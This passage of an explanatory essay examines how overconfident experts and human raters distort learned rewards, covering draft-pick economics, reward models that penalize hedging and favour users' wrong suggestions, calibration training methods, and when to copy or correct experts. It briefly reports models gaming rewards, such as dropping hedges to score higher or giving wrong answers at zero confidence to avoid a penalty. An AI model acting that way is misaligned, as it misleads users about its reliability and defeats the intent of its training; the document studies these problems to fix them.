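Even that may be too hopeful for overconfident experts. The result assumes that the expert behaves in every setting exactly like someone with a slightly different reward, which is reasonable for a person who has slightly misunderstood the goal. A team that doubles the odds and values a star at 4.5 acts like a team that values one at 9, but only when it has to guess the odds. If it must choose between a solid player and a lottery with a known 15% chance of a star, it correctly refuses the lottery, whereas a system that learned a value of 9 would take it.

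### Refitting with different amounts of overconfidence

An analyst who can't measure overconfidence precisely can still test whether it matters for the decision. They can fit the model several times, assuming a different evidence weight K each time, and see which recommendations change.

In the draft model, prices show that the team pays an extra $0.5 million for each point of a prospect's grade. Dividing that amount by K gives the value of a unit of quality. A prospect graded 4 will bring 1 extra unit on average, so the team should pay at most the value of one unit more for him than for an average prospect.

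| Assumed K | Value of a unit | Pay $0.5 million extra? | Pay $1.2 million extra? | Pay $2.5 million extra? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (calibrated) | $2.00 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.35 | $1.43 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.50 | $1.00 million | Yes | No | No |
| 0.80 | $0.63 million | Yes | No | No |

Every row fits the prices equally well, so the fit can't show which K is right. Only the middle decision depends on K, and it changes at about 0.42, so the analyst only needs to know whether K is above or below that figure. Comparing old forecasts with results can show this, with a slope of 0.25/0.42, or about 0.6, as the dividing line. If players whose forecasts differed by 10 points differed by less than 6 in their results, the team should refuse to pay $1.2 million.

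The same check works for the allowances that Kim and colleagues use. When nobody knows the right ones, they similarly suggest starting with generous allowances and tightening them while watching how well the learned reward performs. With no allowance, every possible value of a star in the earlier table justifies taking the 15% lottery over a solid player, because the lottery is the better choice whenever a star is worth more than about 6.7. With an allowance of 0.05, only some of the possible values justify it.

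The range of K has to be wide enough to include the true value. Trying only 0.25 to 0.35 would have made the $1.2 million price look safe. The analyst should also try other kinds of explanation, for example by refitting the model on the assumption that the team pays only for stars. A decision that stays the same at every level of overconfidence may still change if the team wants something else.

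## Reward models trained on overconfident raters

A person who rates a language model's answers is in much the same position as a team comparing two prospects. If she picks an answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine, her choice doesn't show whether she wanted the wrong dose or thought it was right. Either way, a reward model trained on her choice will score the wrong dose higher.

Overconfidence can distort ratings in two ways. A rater may be too sure of a false belief and mark down correct answers that contradict it. Or she may rely too much on an assured tone as evidence that an answer is accurate.

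### How a rater's certainty gets into the scores

Suppose raters value a correct answer at 3 points and a wrong one at 0. Three raters compare a wrong answer with a correct one. Two have weak evidence for the wrong answer and should be 55% sure of it. The third knows the subject and is 95% sure of the correct answer.

A rater who is 55% sure that the wrong answer is right values it 0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 3 = 0.3 points more than the correct one. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability of choice, and it gives her a 57% chance of picking the wrong answer. The rater who knows the subject picks it 6% of the time. On average the wrong answer wins 40% of comparisons, so a reward model trained on many of them scores the correct answer 0.39 points higher.

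Now suppose the two poorly informed raters are 95% sure on the same weak evidence. They pick the wrong answer 94% of the time, so the wrong answer wins 65% of all comparisons and the reward model scores it 0.60 points higher. The raters care about accuracy as much as before. When they were calibrated, the two who knew little wavered, and the one who knew the subject decided the result. When the two are overconfident, they outvote her, and hiring more raters in the same proportions won't change that.

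Raters' preference for confident answers has a different effect. Suppose being correct adds 1 point to an answer's score and a confident tone adds 1.5. A confident wrong answer scores 0.5 points higher than a hedged correct one, such as "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott", and raters choose it 62% of the time. A language model trained to earn these scores gains 1.5 points whenever it drops a hedge, even on questions it gets wrong.

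The rater's preference for confident answers may have been sensible at first. If a model's confident answers are right 80% of the time and its hedged answers 50% of the time, a rater who can't check the facts should prefer the confident ones. But once training has made every answer sound confident, she can no longer use tone to judge which answers are more likely to be right.

### What raters miss in assertive answers

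In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether tone affects people's ability to spot mistakes. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively, then asked crowdworkers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google and mark the errors in each answer. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

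| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. The 300 checked answers covered five styles, so each figure in the last column comes from about 60 answers, and the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be due to chance. Cautious answers were also shorter, which left less room for mistakes. But chance can't easily explain why crowdworkers reported only about a tenth as many errors in assertive answers as the researchers did. A bigger worry is that the researchers knew what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased.

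A separate group rated the overall quality of each answer. Quality ratings were strongly correlated with assertiveness (0.68), though that alone doesn't show which influenced the other. In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating far more than getting facts wrong. Raters also marked answers as less factual when researchers had secretly replaced them with answers to other questions. Being off topic doesn't make a statement false, so a bad first impression seems to have affected the fact-checking.

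### How reward models score doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for expressions of doubt and certainty in four datasets used to train a public reward model. Raters disliked doubt. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers they rejected and 4.47% of those they chose, and in direct comparisons hedged answers won 9% less often than plain ones. Raters didn't particularly like displays of certainty either, since phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected answers.

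A plain statement may already sound certain. In another of their experiments, people decided whether to rely on an AI's answer after seeing only its opening. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, and on hedged openings only about 10% of the time. That suggests people treat a hedge as a warning about accuracy. Raters might also just find hedges tedious to read, and we can't tell from their choices alone whether they dislike the hedges or believe hedged answers are worse.

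The reward model penalized hedging much more than the raters did. On questions about capital cities, its average score was 4.03 for plain answers, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged answers means that the plain answer should win 99.7% of the time. The comparison with the raters is rough, because questions about capitals may not resemble most of the training data, but it suggests that a slight bias in the ratings can lead to a severe bias in the scores.

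To hold quality constant, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, compared two copies of the same answer, one with a confidence score of 0 to 3 and the other with a score of 7 to 10. The reward models they tested consistently gave the more confident copy a higher reward, even when raters had rejected the answer.

Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the model Zhou and colleagues used and four newer ones, including the top model in a standard ranking. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When a hedged answer and a direct one were both wrong, all five models tended to score the direct one higher. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

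They also took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

Penalising hedges matters because hedges can help people catch errors. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged whether a partner had followed an instruction to place a puzzle piece. They accepted 78.3% of wrong moves when the partner's message was generic and 36.4% when it was hedged. Hedging also made them better at telling right moves from wrong ones. The benefit depends on which messages are hedged. When a measure of uncertainty determined this, people accepted 50.2% of wrong moves and didn't show the same improvement in telling right moves from wrong ones.

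### Modelling what the rater believes

If a learner had access to what a rater believed about each answer, it could treat her rating as a judgment of what she thought she saw. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) works out when this would recover her values. It mentions an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and gave feedback to train it to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be grasping it, so people approved. A learner that accounted for the illusion would infer that they wanted the ball grasped.

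In their theory, a person cares about certain features of an AI's behaviour and gives each a weight. The learner wants the true value, but sees only the rating:

true value = the sum over features of (amount really present × weight)

rating = the sum over features of (amount the rater believes is present × weight)

Lang and Forré assume that the learner knows the features, how much of each is really present, and how much of each the rater believes is present. Only the weights are unknown. Several sets of weights may fit all the ratings but give different true values for some behaviour. The ambiguity is the set of all differences between the true values and the values given by any other set of weights that fits the same ratings.

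In one of their examples, a person rating computer programs cares about security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the program is valid. One program is valid but has a vulnerability that she overlooks, and none of the others has one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a valid program is worth 2 points to her and a vulnerability subtracts 5. She gives the program 2 points when its true value is −3.

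A learner that assumes the rater notices everything will conclude that she gives vulnerabilities zero weight. If the learner instead knows that she missed a vulnerability in the code she rated, it will conclude that her ratings provide no evidence about that weight. The weight could then be −5 or +5, and a learner that settled on +5 would reward insecure code.

She then rates another program, notices its vulnerability, and gives it −3 points. The learner with access to what she noticed can now infer that a vulnerability costs 5 points, even though she still hasn't noticed the earlier one. The learner that assumes she notices everything has two valid, vulnerable programs rated 2 and −3, and the penalty that fits them best is 2.5 points, half the true one.

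The ambiguity disappears if every change to the weights that preserves all the ratings also preserves the true value of every possible behaviour. Lang and Forré call such a belief model "complete". A belief model is complete if the real features of every possible behaviour can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the features the rater believed she saw in the cases she rated. For this to hold in the example, she had to believe at least once that a vulnerability was present.

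It is hard to know what raters believe. Hosking and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how an assertive tone affects those beliefs, since crowdworkers reported errors in about 2% of assertive answers and the researchers found errors in about 25%. But Lang and Forré's method requires the rater's belief about each answer, which can't be recovered from an average. The problem is harder still when a rater is sure of a falsehood, because someone has to discover that she believes it.

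Lang and Forré show that the learner can use a broader model instead of the exact one, provided the broader model can express every combination of true values and ratings that the exact one can. If it is also complete, it gives the right answer. However, a broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity, and often more, so the learner may need ratings of many more cases. They suggest building such a model from features that large AI models have already learned, but their work is theoretical and they leave the experiments to others.

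### Checking the answers

The most direct remedy is to have a program check answers instead of asking raters what is true. The program can run code or compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution. In the example with three raters, such a check would determine what was correct whatever they believed. But it needs a reliable answer key, and nobody has one for whether a summary is fair or advice is wise. Even for code, tests can miss the same vulnerability that the rater missed.

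When there is no answer key, a language model can help raters look things up. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people working alone produced worse training labels than people working with language models, particularly on objective questions, where models with search tools are good at checking facts.

On subjective questions, the same kind of help may only make raters more confident. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 people and more than 7,000 labels. Suggestions from a language model raised raters' confidence and pulled their labels towards the model's, but didn't make the raters any faster.

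### Asking raters how sure they are

Ratings usually record which answer someone chose but not how sure she was. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that when people are unsure but have to give a rating, their rating may not reflect any preference. Letting them say "I don't know" would remove some of these ratings.

Giving confident raters more weight can favor the wrong answer. Two of the same three raters say they are 95% sure of the wrong answer, and the third says she is 95% sure of the correct one. If we treat the raters as independent and take their confidence at face value, the wrong answer has a 95% chance of being correct. But if the first two were right only 55% of the time when they said 95% on questions with known answers, using 55% for them gives a 93% chance that the third rater is right.

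So stated confidence is useful mainly when the analyst can correct it using the rater's track record. The record has to come from similar questions, because a doctor who is well calibrated about asthma may not be about rare cancers. The calculation also assumes that raters make mistakes independently, and a hundred raters who learned the same falsehood from the same textbook provide little more evidence than one.

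Without such a record, confidence can be a poor guide. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared people's judgements of which stories were alike with a language model's, with confidence in each judgement rated from 1 to 5. When the person's and the model's confidence were both 5, they agreed 97% of the time. When the model's confidence was 4, confident people agreed with it no more often than chance, while less confident people agreed somewhat more often. Agreeing with a language model doesn't make a rater right, but these results give little reason to trust the more confident raters.

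### Bringing in experts

A company could have specialists rate the answers or settle disagreements. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that reward models often already outperform non-expert raters, so only the best human ratings can improve them.

*Whose Gold?* (2026) compares ordinary crowdworkers with screened specialists who labelled the same answers. Both groups' labels ranked the language models in the same order, but the groups disagreed on many individual answers. Those disagreements matter for reward models, which learn from the individual labels. Three language models used as judges all agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the specialists, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A company that uses a language model to screen its experts' ratings may therefore discard some of the expert judgments it paid for.

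The disagreement doesn't show that the specialists were right. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds that even experts can judge citations lazily, by rules of thumb. An expert who judges an answer by its number of citations makes much the same mistake as a crowdworker who judges it by tone. The paper recommends explicit criteria and tools that show raters the relevant passage from the source.

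Experts are also expensive. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) offered $250 an hour to specialists, including some in each of 30 college-level subjects, and still struggled to get them to agree about long answers. Asking them to concentrate on major errors and omissions helped. Adjudication works best when experts make different mistakes and can explain them to each other, but it fails when the whole profession shares a mistake, because the adjudicator will confirm it.

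### Training for calibration

Developers can also leave the ratings alone and change the training so that it no longer rewards unjustified confidence. Leng and colleagues tried two methods. One, PPO-M, trains the reward model on extra comparisons between two copies of the same answer, one stating high confidence and the other low. The high-confidence copy should score higher if raters chose the answer, and the low-confidence copy should score higher if they rejected it.

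The other, PPO-C, adjusts the score while the language model is learning:

adjusted score = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the answer's score with the confidence statement removed, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the average is 1, an answer that scores 2 gets an adjusted score of 2.8 when the model says it is 90% sure and 1.2 when it says 10%. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 at 90% and 0.8 at 10%.

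Leng and colleagues' PPO-C cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on a set of common-sense questions from 17 percentage points to 5, while accuracy stayed at about 77%. But on maths problems that the model had to answer without showing its working, it was right only about a tenth of the time, and the gap fell only from 88 points to 80. PPO-C lowered the model's confidence in general but hardly improved how well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On the common-sense questions, the chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one was about 58% both before and after.

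The formula may be part of the cause. The adjustment is linear in s, so a model does best by reporting 100% when its expected score is above average and 0% when it is below average, rather than an intermediate value such as 70%.

Fein and colleagues edit the finished reward model instead. They measure how its internal activity differs, on average, between hedged and direct versions of the same answers, and subtract that difference. This reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models and left their average accuracy on a general test at 70.1%. A similar edit for stated confidence was less reliable. In one model, the correlation between the confidence it favoured and the answer's correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39, but in another it fell from 0.35 to 0.13. A weaker edit avoided that drop, so developers would have to tune the strength of the edit for each model.

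Fein and colleagues couldn't use the same approach to make the reward models agree less with users' wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less agreement with correct ones. Perhaps a hedge is a simple enough feature to subtract, while telling a false belief from a true one requires knowing the facts.

When answers are checkable, developers can reward honest probabilities directly. The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines correctness with a penalty for misplaced confidence:

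reward = c − (q − c)²

c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and q is the model's stated confidence. The penalty is the one already described for scouts' forecasts, so the model does best by stating the true probability p, and its expected reward is then p². An answer with an 80% chance of being correct earns 0.64 on average and one with a 40% chance earns 0.16, so the model should still give the likelier answer.

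Both parts of the formula are necessary. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained a small language model with different rewards. With the penalty alone, accuracy fell to zero, because a model can avoid any penalty by giving wrong answers and saying it has no confidence in them. With correctness alone, the model got 63% of medium-difficulty questions right, but the gap between confidence and accuracy was 36 points. With both, accuracy was still 63%, but the gap was only 4 points.

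A simpler scheme lets the model decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than, for example, 75% sure, with 1 point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of 3 points for an error. At exactly 75%, the expected score for answering is 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as for declining. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that 11 leading models almost never declined when told the penalty, which ranged from 1 to 100, so they would need training as well as instructions.

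Calibration training also needs someone to decide which answers are correct. If raters decide, the model learns to predict their judgments. If an answer is false but 90% of raters accept it, the model gets the highest reward under the formula above by giving that answer and stating 90% confidence.

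## Deciding when to copy the experts and when to correct them

A program that copies experts learns what they usually decide when they have the same information, and leaves out the effects of tiredness, boredom and mood. This can make it more accurate than the experts, but it still repeats any mistake they make every time.

### What copying removes and what it keeps

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, compared 29 clinical psychologists with simple formulas that imitated them. The psychologists had used 861 psychiatric patients' scores on a personality questionnaire to judge whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights on the 11 scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings. He didn't use the real diagnoses to choose the weights, yet for 25 of the 29 psychologists the formula matched the diagnoses better than the psychologist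 did. When he fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

The gain was small. The average correlation with the diagnoses, where 1 would be perfect agreement, rose from 0.28 to 0.31. Goldberg's figures show roughly where the difference came from:

psychologist's accuracy (0.28) ≈ formula's accuracy (0.31) × consistency (0.77) + what the formula misses (0.05)

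Inconsistency lowered the psychologists' accuracy by about 0.07. They also noticed things that a weighted sum leaves out, which raised their accuracy by about 0.05, and the formula did not capture that gain.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better still, at 0.35. A formula fitted to that average did slightly worse than the average, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. A reward model trained on many raters also averages their judgements, so it gets much of this benefit from the start.

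Neither method removes an error that the judges share. Goldberg quotes a warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges have the same misconception about some piece of information, a formula that imitates them will reproduce it. Overconfidence is a clear example of such an error. In the earlier model of the draft, scouts give a prospect's grade a weight of 0.5 when the right weight is 0.25. Suppose that their moods also add random errors with a variance of 0.25 to their forecasts, and that careers reveal players' true quality.

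| Forecasts | Correlation with results | Slope of results on forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| The scouts' own | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| A formula that copies the scouts | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| The formula with the right weight | 0.50 | 1 |

The copy ranks players as well as anyone could from these grades, but its forecasts are twice as extreme as they should be. A study that measures only correlation would not detect this error, because doubling every forecast doesn't change a correlation.

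The experts' weights may not be very useful anyway. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviews five comparisons, including Dawes's 1971 study of graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with professors' later ratings of the students. The correlation was 0.25 for a formula that imitated the committee, and 0.48 for one that ignored the committee and gave equal weight to exam scores, college grades and the college's selectivity. Only 23 students had usable committee ratings, so the 0.19 could easily be wrong by 0.3 or more.

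Dawes and his colleague Corrigan also tried thousands of formulas with weights that were random except that each piece of information counted in the right direction. The table gives the average correlations with the true answers.

| Task | Judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, predicted at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
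| Students' grades, predicted at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the weights copied from experts every time, and random weights did about as well as the copied ones. Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining the information. Copying experts therefore reproduces their poor weighting along with their good choice of variables.

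Larger reviews also find that formulas copied from judges are, on average, more accurate than the judges. In a 2007 draft of *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth combined results from 259 task settings in 78 papers. Judges' answers correlated 0.55 on average with the right answers, and their formulas' answers correlated 0.64. The draft tests the formulas on the same cases used to fit them, which probably overstates their accuracy. The version published in 2008 covers 249 settings from 86 papers.

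Karelaia and Hogarth found that copying helped less when the judges had more expertise. In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) analyzed 52 tasks, excluding studies in which judges received feedback. The average gain in correlation was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, with a margin of error that included zero. Their estimates rose considerably when they allowed for measurement error in a subset of the tasks, and they don't consider the difference between experts and novices firmly established. Still, a team hoping to improve on experienced scouts by imitating them may gain very little.

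Inconsistency in expert decisions can also help a program that learns from results as well as decisions. If a manager who normally rejects people with low test scores hires a few of them on careless days, their performance on the job can show that the test matters less than the manager thinks. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) develops a model in which algorithms can remove the bias in past human decisions only if those decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise, the algorithms in the model preserve the bias or make it worse.

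### A rule for choosing

Take the team that refused two later picks for an early one. Copying the team means keeping the early pick, and correcting it means making the trade. If p is the probability that the refusal was a mistake, an analyst who wants the smallest average loss should correct when

p × (loss from copying a mistake) > (1 − p) × (loss from overriding a real goal)

As before, if the team was overconfident and values a star at 3 units, keeping is worth 1.00 and trading 1.18, so copying loses 0.18. If the team knew the odds and values a star at 10 units, keeping is worth 2.4 and trading 2.3, so correcting loses 0.10. The expected losses are equal when p, the probability that the team was overconfident, is 0.10 / (0.18 + 0.10), or about 0.36. An analyst who thinks the two explanations are equally likely should make the trade, because p is then 0.5.

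Here p is the probability that the choice was wrong. It can be lower than the probability that the team is overconfident. For example, a team that overrates its prospects but values a star at 8 units was right to keep the pick, because at the true odds keeping is worth 2.00 units and trading is worth 1.98.

A less obvious problem is that the rule compares losses to different possible teams, whose values have no natural common scale. Multiplying all of a team's values by ten wouldn't change any of its choices, but it would make its losses look ten times as large. The figure of 0.36 depends on the assumption that a solid player matters equally to both possible teams. We could instead assume that a star matters equally to both, or that the early pick does, in which case we would divide each loss by the value of the kept pick.

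| What matters equally to both teams | Loss from copying a mistake | Loss from overriding a real goal | Correct if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solid player | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| The early pick | 0.18 / 1.00 = 0.18 | 0.10 / 2.4 = 0.042 | 0.19 |
| A star | 0.18 / 3 = 0.06 | 0.10 / 10 = 0.01 | 0.14 |

An analyst who puts p at 25% would copy the team in the first row and correct it in the other two. More data on the team's choices can't show which row is right.

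For football, the first row is the easiest to defend, because solid players have a market price. If a solid player is a regular starter, worth $4.8 million a season in Massey and Thaler's price list, the losses are about $860,000 and $480,000. Even dollars aren't a perfectly neutral scale, since a team that loves stars may get more satisfaction from each extra dollar it can spend on one. It makes sense to try several scales and see whether the decision changes, as with the different levels of overconfidence earlier.

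Economists who advise governments face similar choices. A worker who never changes the default savings rate may find the paperwork a real burden, or may not have thought about it. Goldin and Reck (2018) call this uncertainty "normative ambiguity" in *Rationalizations and mistakes*.

The rule can also be used to work out how much to spend on learning the team's goal. At a p of 50%, with a solid player as the unit, correcting the team loses 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 units on average. Knowing the team's goal for certain would avoid that loss, so it is worth up to 0.05 units, or about $240,000 a season. Asking the general manager to make choices with known odds would cost far less.

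### When correcting is safer

Correcting the experts is safest when the analyst can see results. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long patients survived. But the doctors had also recorded specific features of each biopsy, and a formula based on those features did predict survival. With the survival records, an analyst could keep the doctors' observations and replace their way of combining them. Without those records, an analyst would have had little reason to prefer the formula.

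The bias also has to keep the same direction. Suppose scouts forecast that a prospect will be 2 units better than average when the right forecast is 1. Halving the forecast fixes it. But if next year's scouts are too timid and forecast 0.5, halving gives 0.25, which is even further from 1. Scouts who learn that the analyst is halving their forecasts may also start to exaggerate them, so the analyst has to keep checking forecasts against results.

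Experts who know things that a formula doesn't should be copied, or at least corrected less. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data on tasks with more than three pieces of information, judges' answers had an average correlation of 0.62 with the right answers when the judges had to find the information themselves, and 0.46 when researchers gave it to them. The judges who found their own information may have used things that the researchers didn't record, and a formula that replaced them would lose that knowledge.

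An analyst can often keep it by adjusting the expert's forecast instead of discarding it:

corrected forecast = average + slope × (expert's forecast − average)

In the earlier scouting example, the average was 50 and the slope was 0.625, so a forecast of 82 becomes 70. If a scout raises a forecast because of something only the scout noticed, the corrected forecast also rises 0.625 points for each point the scout adds.

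Learning the experts' goal is better than copying their policy when the environment changes, because a copied policy is tied to the setting in which the experts acted, as Villin and colleagues point out. When the NFL cut pay for top draft picks in 2011, a program that copied old trades would have kept offering the old terms. A program that had learned the teams' goal could have calculated new terms from the new salaries. But if it had learned the teams' overconfidence as a preference for star players, it would have carried that error into the new terms. A correction for overconfidence that was measured under the old rules may also not hold under the new ones.

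Whether to correct the experts also depends on whether the team can undo the decision. Suppose it could reverse a mistaken correction after one of the player's five seasons and avoid the loss from the other four. The loss from overriding a real goal would fall from 0.10 to 0.02, and correcting would make sense at any p above 10%. A draft trade is usually final, so the team needs better evidence before it departs from its experts. It can reduce the risk by first correcting only a few minor decisions and tracking the results.

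### Courses between copying and correcting

The analyst can correct the experts' forecasts but let them choose the goal. Dawes describes how this approach settled a 1974 dispute in Denver, when the police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets. The police said the new bullets would be better at stopping someone from shooting back, and opponents said they would cause far worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets.

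The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what they wanted from a bullet, and asked the ballistics experts only how well each bullet met each of those criteria. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much weight to give stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders, so the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that was more effective than the one the police were using and less likely to cause injury, and the city council accepted it. In the draft, the general manager or owner would say how much a star is worth, and the analyst would estimate the odds of getting one.

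The analyst could also show the experts the correction and ask whether they agree. For example, the analyst could tell the general manager that only 20% of the prospects he gave a 40% chance became stars, then offer the trade again. If he now accepts, his earlier refusal was probably a mistake. If he still refuses, he may value stars that highly, or he may not believe the figures apply to this player.

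People often reject a formula for the second reason. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital tried a formula that had diagnosed psychosis more accurately than clinicians, but dropped it because it made "obvious errors". The clinicians presumably noticed their own errors less. Agreement isn't conclusive either, since a manager may defer to an analyst who sounds sure. It helps to ask the manager how much he values a star before showing him what that value implies for the trade.

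The analyst can also keep several possible rewards and look for an action that does reasonably well under all of them. Kim and colleagues' method produces such a set. In the refused trade, the team could ask for one more late pick with a 10% chance of a solid player. The trade would then be worth 1.28 to a team that values a star at 3 units, compared with 1.00 for keeping the early pick. For a team that values a star at 10 units, both options would be worth 2.4.

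| | Star worth 3 | Star worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the early pick | 1.00 | 2.40 |
| Accept the original offer | 1.18 | 2.30 |
| Accept with an extra late pick | 1.28 | 2.40 |

With the extra pick, the trade is at least as good as keeping under either reward, so the analyst doesn't have to decide how likely each reward is or how to compare them. If the other team refuses, the analyst has to return to the rule or keep the pick until there is better evidence. Waiting copies the experts by default, and at a p of 50% it loses 0.09 units on average, almost twice as much as correcting.

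### Whose standard defines a mistake

So far, a mistake has meant a choice that fails the chooser's own goal. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, similarly define mistakes as things people wouldn't do if they could fully assess the likely consequences. By this standard, a general manager who keeps a pick is mistaken if he would trade down once he understood the odds, even if he is happy with his choice, but not if he would still keep the pick.

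Nobody can observe what a fully informed manager would do. Kőszegi and Rabin get around this problem by adding assumptions about what people want, such as that money is worth the same whichever way a coin lands.

In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim sees serious conceptual problems both in inferring well-being from choices and in measuring it directly. He and Antonio Rangel propose instead to define what is good for people in terms of what they choose. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice depends on something irrelevant, such as which option comes first on a list, neither is better.

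The framework still allows an analyst to discard a choice when other evidence shows that the person misunderstood the options. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of Americans in Britain who look the wrong way and step into traffic. We can conclude that they didn't see the car without a theory of their hidden desires. Similarly, if a general manager's forecasts repeatedly prove too extreme, an analyst could have reason to discard his draft-day choices and infer what he wants from his choices with known odds.

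The two approaches can therefore lead to the same answer on overconfidence. They differ more when the facts are clear but a person's choices conflict. Suppose a manager keeps a pick after watching a prospect's best games and trades it after seeing a table of averages, though he knows the same facts both times. Under Kőszegi and Rabin's definition, we would ask which choice serves his real goal. Bernheim and Rangel's framework ranks neither option above the other, so an analyst using it has no grounds to override either choice.

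The economist Robert Sugden objects to the search for a real goal. In work with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he criticises economists who try to "purify" people's preferences by removing the effects of psychological error. These economists seem to imagine a perfectly rational person inside the ordinary one, whose wishes would appear if the errors were removed. But someone who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter may have no deeper preference between them. Sugden thinks economists should care about giving people opportunities to choose, whether or not their choices are consistent.

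If he is right, there may be no reward behind inconsistent choices for a program to find. The program might still fit a reward to those choices reasonably well, and then use it to overrule the people who made them.

Sugden's objection has less force against correcting a forecast. The chance that a prospect becomes a star isn't part of anyone's preferences, and if forecasts of 40% come true only 20% of the time, they are wrong whatever the forecaster wants. But better odds don't determine what the manager should do with them. Showing the manager the correction and letting him choose again respects Sugden's concern and comes close to Kőszegi and Rabin's test of what he'd do if he understood the consequences. When there's time to ask, this is usually better than overriding him.

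### Applying the rule

In the draft, players' careers provide good evidence about teams' forecasts, and there's little sign that teams know something special about the players they trade up for. Brill and Wyner's figures for the Dolphins' trade up to the 3rd pick can be compared on two scales, each of which sets the first pick at 1. In average surplus, the two picks the Dolphins gave up were worth 2.40 and the pick they got was worth 1.02. But the 3rd pick gave them a better chance of finding a player at least as valuable as the quarterback Jared Goff, at 0.893 to 0.639. If both scales matter equally, a team should refuse such a trade whenever p is above about 16%. To raise that threshold to 50%, the first pick's chance of an elite player would have to matter about 5.4 times as much as its surplus. That's hard to justify for a defensive end, which is what the Dolphins chose. A team without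 a good quarterback has a much stronger case for trading up to get one. It should correct its forecasts but let its owner decide what a great quarterback is worth.

A bail court should correct how judges rank defendants by risk, but let the judges or the law decide how many to release. If a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, a program can suggest which 800 are the least risky without changing how she weighs crime against liberty. This might override other goals the judges have, such as avoiding racial disparities, but Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations suggest the loss would be small. Judges may still have information that the program lacks, so the court could let them override its suggestions, then check whether the overrides reduce failures to return to court when the number released stays the same.

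Whether to copy raters or correct them depends on what they are judging. If they prefer an answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine, they have almost certainly made a mistake, and copying it could do great harm. If copying a mistake would be 100 times as bad as overriding a real preference, correcting is worthwhile whenever p, the probability of a mistake, is above about 1%. When they prefer one poem to another, there is usually no fact for them to be wrong about, so the reward model should copy them. Their dislike of hedged answers could be a mistake about accuracy or a reasonable taste for brevity. To find out which, the developer could show them how often hedged and plain answers have turned out to be right, then ask them to choose again.
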